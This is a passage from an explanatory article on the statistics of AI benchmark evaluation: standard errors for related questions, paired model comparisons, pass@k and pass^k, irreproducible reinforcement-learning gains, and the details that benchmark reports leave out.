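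Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller calculated the standard error for an Anthropic model and got 1.34 points when allowing for this and 0.44 points when not. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, allowing for related questions nearly doubled the standard error.

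Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a test has true-or-false questions, and the model's success rates at T = 1 are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Then the variance between questions (B) is 1/12, and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question is either always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4. Their sum is unchanged, so a single run is as uncertain as before, and adding runs no longer reduces the uncertainty. The average score may also shift. If the success rates are spread evenly from 33% to 100%, the average is 67% at T = 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

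Repeating a run can't correct a faulty setup. Ten runs under a memory limit that is too tight give a precise score for the wrong configuration. Anthropic found that resource limits alone could move a score by 6 points.

### Two models on the same questions

An unusually hard set of questions lowers every model's score, so it affects the difference between two models less than it affects either score. An evaluator can take advantage of this with a paired comparison, which means subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. The variance of the difference is

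variance = (B₁ + B₂ − 2C + W₁/K + W₂/K) / n

where C is the covariance of the two models' success rates. It is large when the models find the same questions hard. The table shows the standard error of the difference if both models have the B and W of the earlier example.

| Method | 1 run per model | 8 runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two averages | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Paired, correlation of 0.5 between success rates | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
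| Paired, correlation of 0.8 between success rates | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |

A lead normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. That threshold is 8.3 points in the top-left cell of the table and 3.5 points in the bottom-right cell. Extra runs also help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the uncertainty that more runs can't reduce.

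Many benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the small differences between models that companies advertise. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks. Miller calculated that detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes 969 questions, and recommended at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The calculation contains an error, and Miller's stated assumptions give about 730. But it also leaves out variation in the models' answers. With one sampled answer per question and the value Miller uses for this variation in another example, the number rises to about 3,600.

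A paired comparison requires the result for each question. Readers who have only the averages from two launch announcements must use the top row of the table, even if both companies used the same questions and setup.

### Success in any try and success in every try

Access@k and Reliable@k, which Faghih and colleagues calculate across phrasings, have counterparts for repeated tries at the same task. Any-of-k success, usually written "pass@k", is the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds, and all-of-k success, written "pass^k", is the chance that all of them do. For a task that a model completes 80% of the time,

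any of 5 = 1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97%

all of 5 = 0.8^5 = 33%

As with phrasings, any-of-k suits users who can retry and check the result, and all-of-k suits work that has to go right every time. Any-of-k also suits measuring the risk from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The ordinary average is the right figure for someone who asks once and acts on the answer.

Evaluators have to calculate these measures for each task and then average them. Applying the formulas to the average score instead can give absurd results, as it does with data from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified.

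| | One try | Any of 5 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured task by task | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Calculated from the average score | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

The model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying helps less and results are more consistent than the average suggests. The bottom row would be correct if every task were equally hard for the model.

If 8 of 10 runs of a task succeeded, 56 of the 252 ways to pick five of those runs contain only successes, so the all-of-5 estimate is 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average. A task with no successes in ten runs gets an estimate of zero, which can also mislead, because a model that solves the task a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

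Whether an improvement seems worthwhile can depend on how many tries the model gets at each task. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks, such as handling bookings and insurance claims. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in the five business areas. With five tries per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it almost disappeared. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. That is valuable to a company whose agent gets one try, but not to one that can run twenty and check them all.

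All-of-k success is especially hard to measure on a small test. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested agents on 119 problems from Chinese chess. In one condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.1% of them per try, 38.7% in at least one of three tries and 5.9% in all three. When the researchers repeatedly drew ten problems at random, the single-try score mostly fell between 3.3% and 43.3%. In half of the draws, the model solved none of the ten problems in all three tries.

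### Gains that disappear in a repeat

In early 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning had made small reasoning models better at mathematics. Many measured the improvement on AIME 2024, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on small tests like AIME 2024 varied by 5 to 15 points.

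They then re-tested the published models on the same software and hardware, using the best settings they found for each model and ten seeds on the small benchmarks. The table shows average scores for some of the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the standard deviation across single runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
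| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS models' developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They interpret FastCuRL's results as overfitting, because it improved on the 2024 problems but its gain on the newer ones was not significant. Among the reinforcement-learning models built on this starting model, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across benchmarks. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, held up much better.

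These results show that the original evidence for the other methods was too weak, but those methods may still have produced small improvements, which a test with 30 problems can easily miss. Even when averaged over several seeds, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

Those models are obsolete, but work from 2026 shows that agents have the same problem. Bjarnason and colleagues used the variation they measured on SWE-bench Verified to calculate how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs to detect a real difference four times out of five. With the median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent. This calculation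 covers only random variation between runs, so a difference detected this way is real for those 500 tasks but may not extend to others.

An experiment in *CausalOdyssey* (2026) accidentally measured how much scores can vary between runs. The software it tested uses several agents in sequence to rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed one agent at a time to measure its contribution, but all of these agents ran after the ranking was complete and could not affect it. Scores on 624 patients still changed by up to 2.4 points, only because the ranking agent had run again at a temperature of 0.3. Someone who didn't know the order of the steps might have concluded that one of the removed agents was making the diagnoses worse.

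Stronger models can need fewer repeats. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of software failures, with three passes per setup. Codex running the weaker model, Luna, found the cause in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases. A rival agent scored 66% to 71%, so either could have won a comparison based on one pass. The share of cases that an agent solved in some passes but not others was 32% to 36% with Luna and 7% to 8% with the stronger model, Sol. An evaluator can measure this share in a small trial before deciding how many runs to do.

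A result that is statistically significant within a single run can still be unreliable. The usual calculation assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next, but a slow server can lower many results in the same run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a small p-value describes the two observed runs and can't establish that the methods behind them differ. It also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results, because this brings back the selection bias that inflates leaderboard scores.

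### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can apply these checks only if evaluators publish enough detail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

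They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which are ordinary question sets without tools. They scored each paper in five areas, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Area | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
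| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so readers couldn't tell whether a score came from one attempt or from a long search. None identified the exact software environment either. Some gave a label for it, but maintainers can change an environment's contents without changing its label. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, leaving out the scaffold area, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, would lower the agent papers' mean from 0.38 to 0.36. These figures don't support their suggestion that the scaffold area pulls the mean down.

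One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, and several scores were close calls. Twelve papers are also too few to represent the field, and papers that introduce a benchmark may differ from company announcements of their latest results. The scores measure disclosure, so a careful experiment could still get a low one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and conclude that evaluation software should record these details automatically.

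The EU Code of Practice requires safety tests to be reproducible and requires developers to give their evaluation teams enough computing power for re-runs, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. A re-run confirms a score if the two results agree within the margin of error.

### What a report must state

An outsider needs the following information to repeat a test. Each item is paired with a case in which a missing detail or an unnoticed fault misled people, or could have.

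- The exact model version, the hosting service and the date. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without renaming it, and Epoch AI considers bugs and instability in hosting services the biggest source of evaluation errors.
- The full prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort, with a check that the service applied them. OpenRouter failed to pass on the effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels.
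- The scaffold and its version, the tools, and the limits on time, memory and tokens. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 points in Pi.
- The benchmark version and the number of questions, including any that the evaluator left out. OpenAI tested o3 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.
- The rules for extracting and grading answers. Verma got 54.59% and 90.37% from the same set of answers.
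- The number of runs, the method of combining them and the standard error. Google compared a Gemini Ultra score based on 32 attempts per question with a GPT-4 score from a simpler method.
- The other configurations and model versions that the evaluator tried, and the reason for publishing this one. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. NAAIMES advises evaluators who refine a test to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.
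- The cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement.
- The result for every question in every run. Without these, nobody else can make a paired comparison or calculate any-of-k and all-of-k success.
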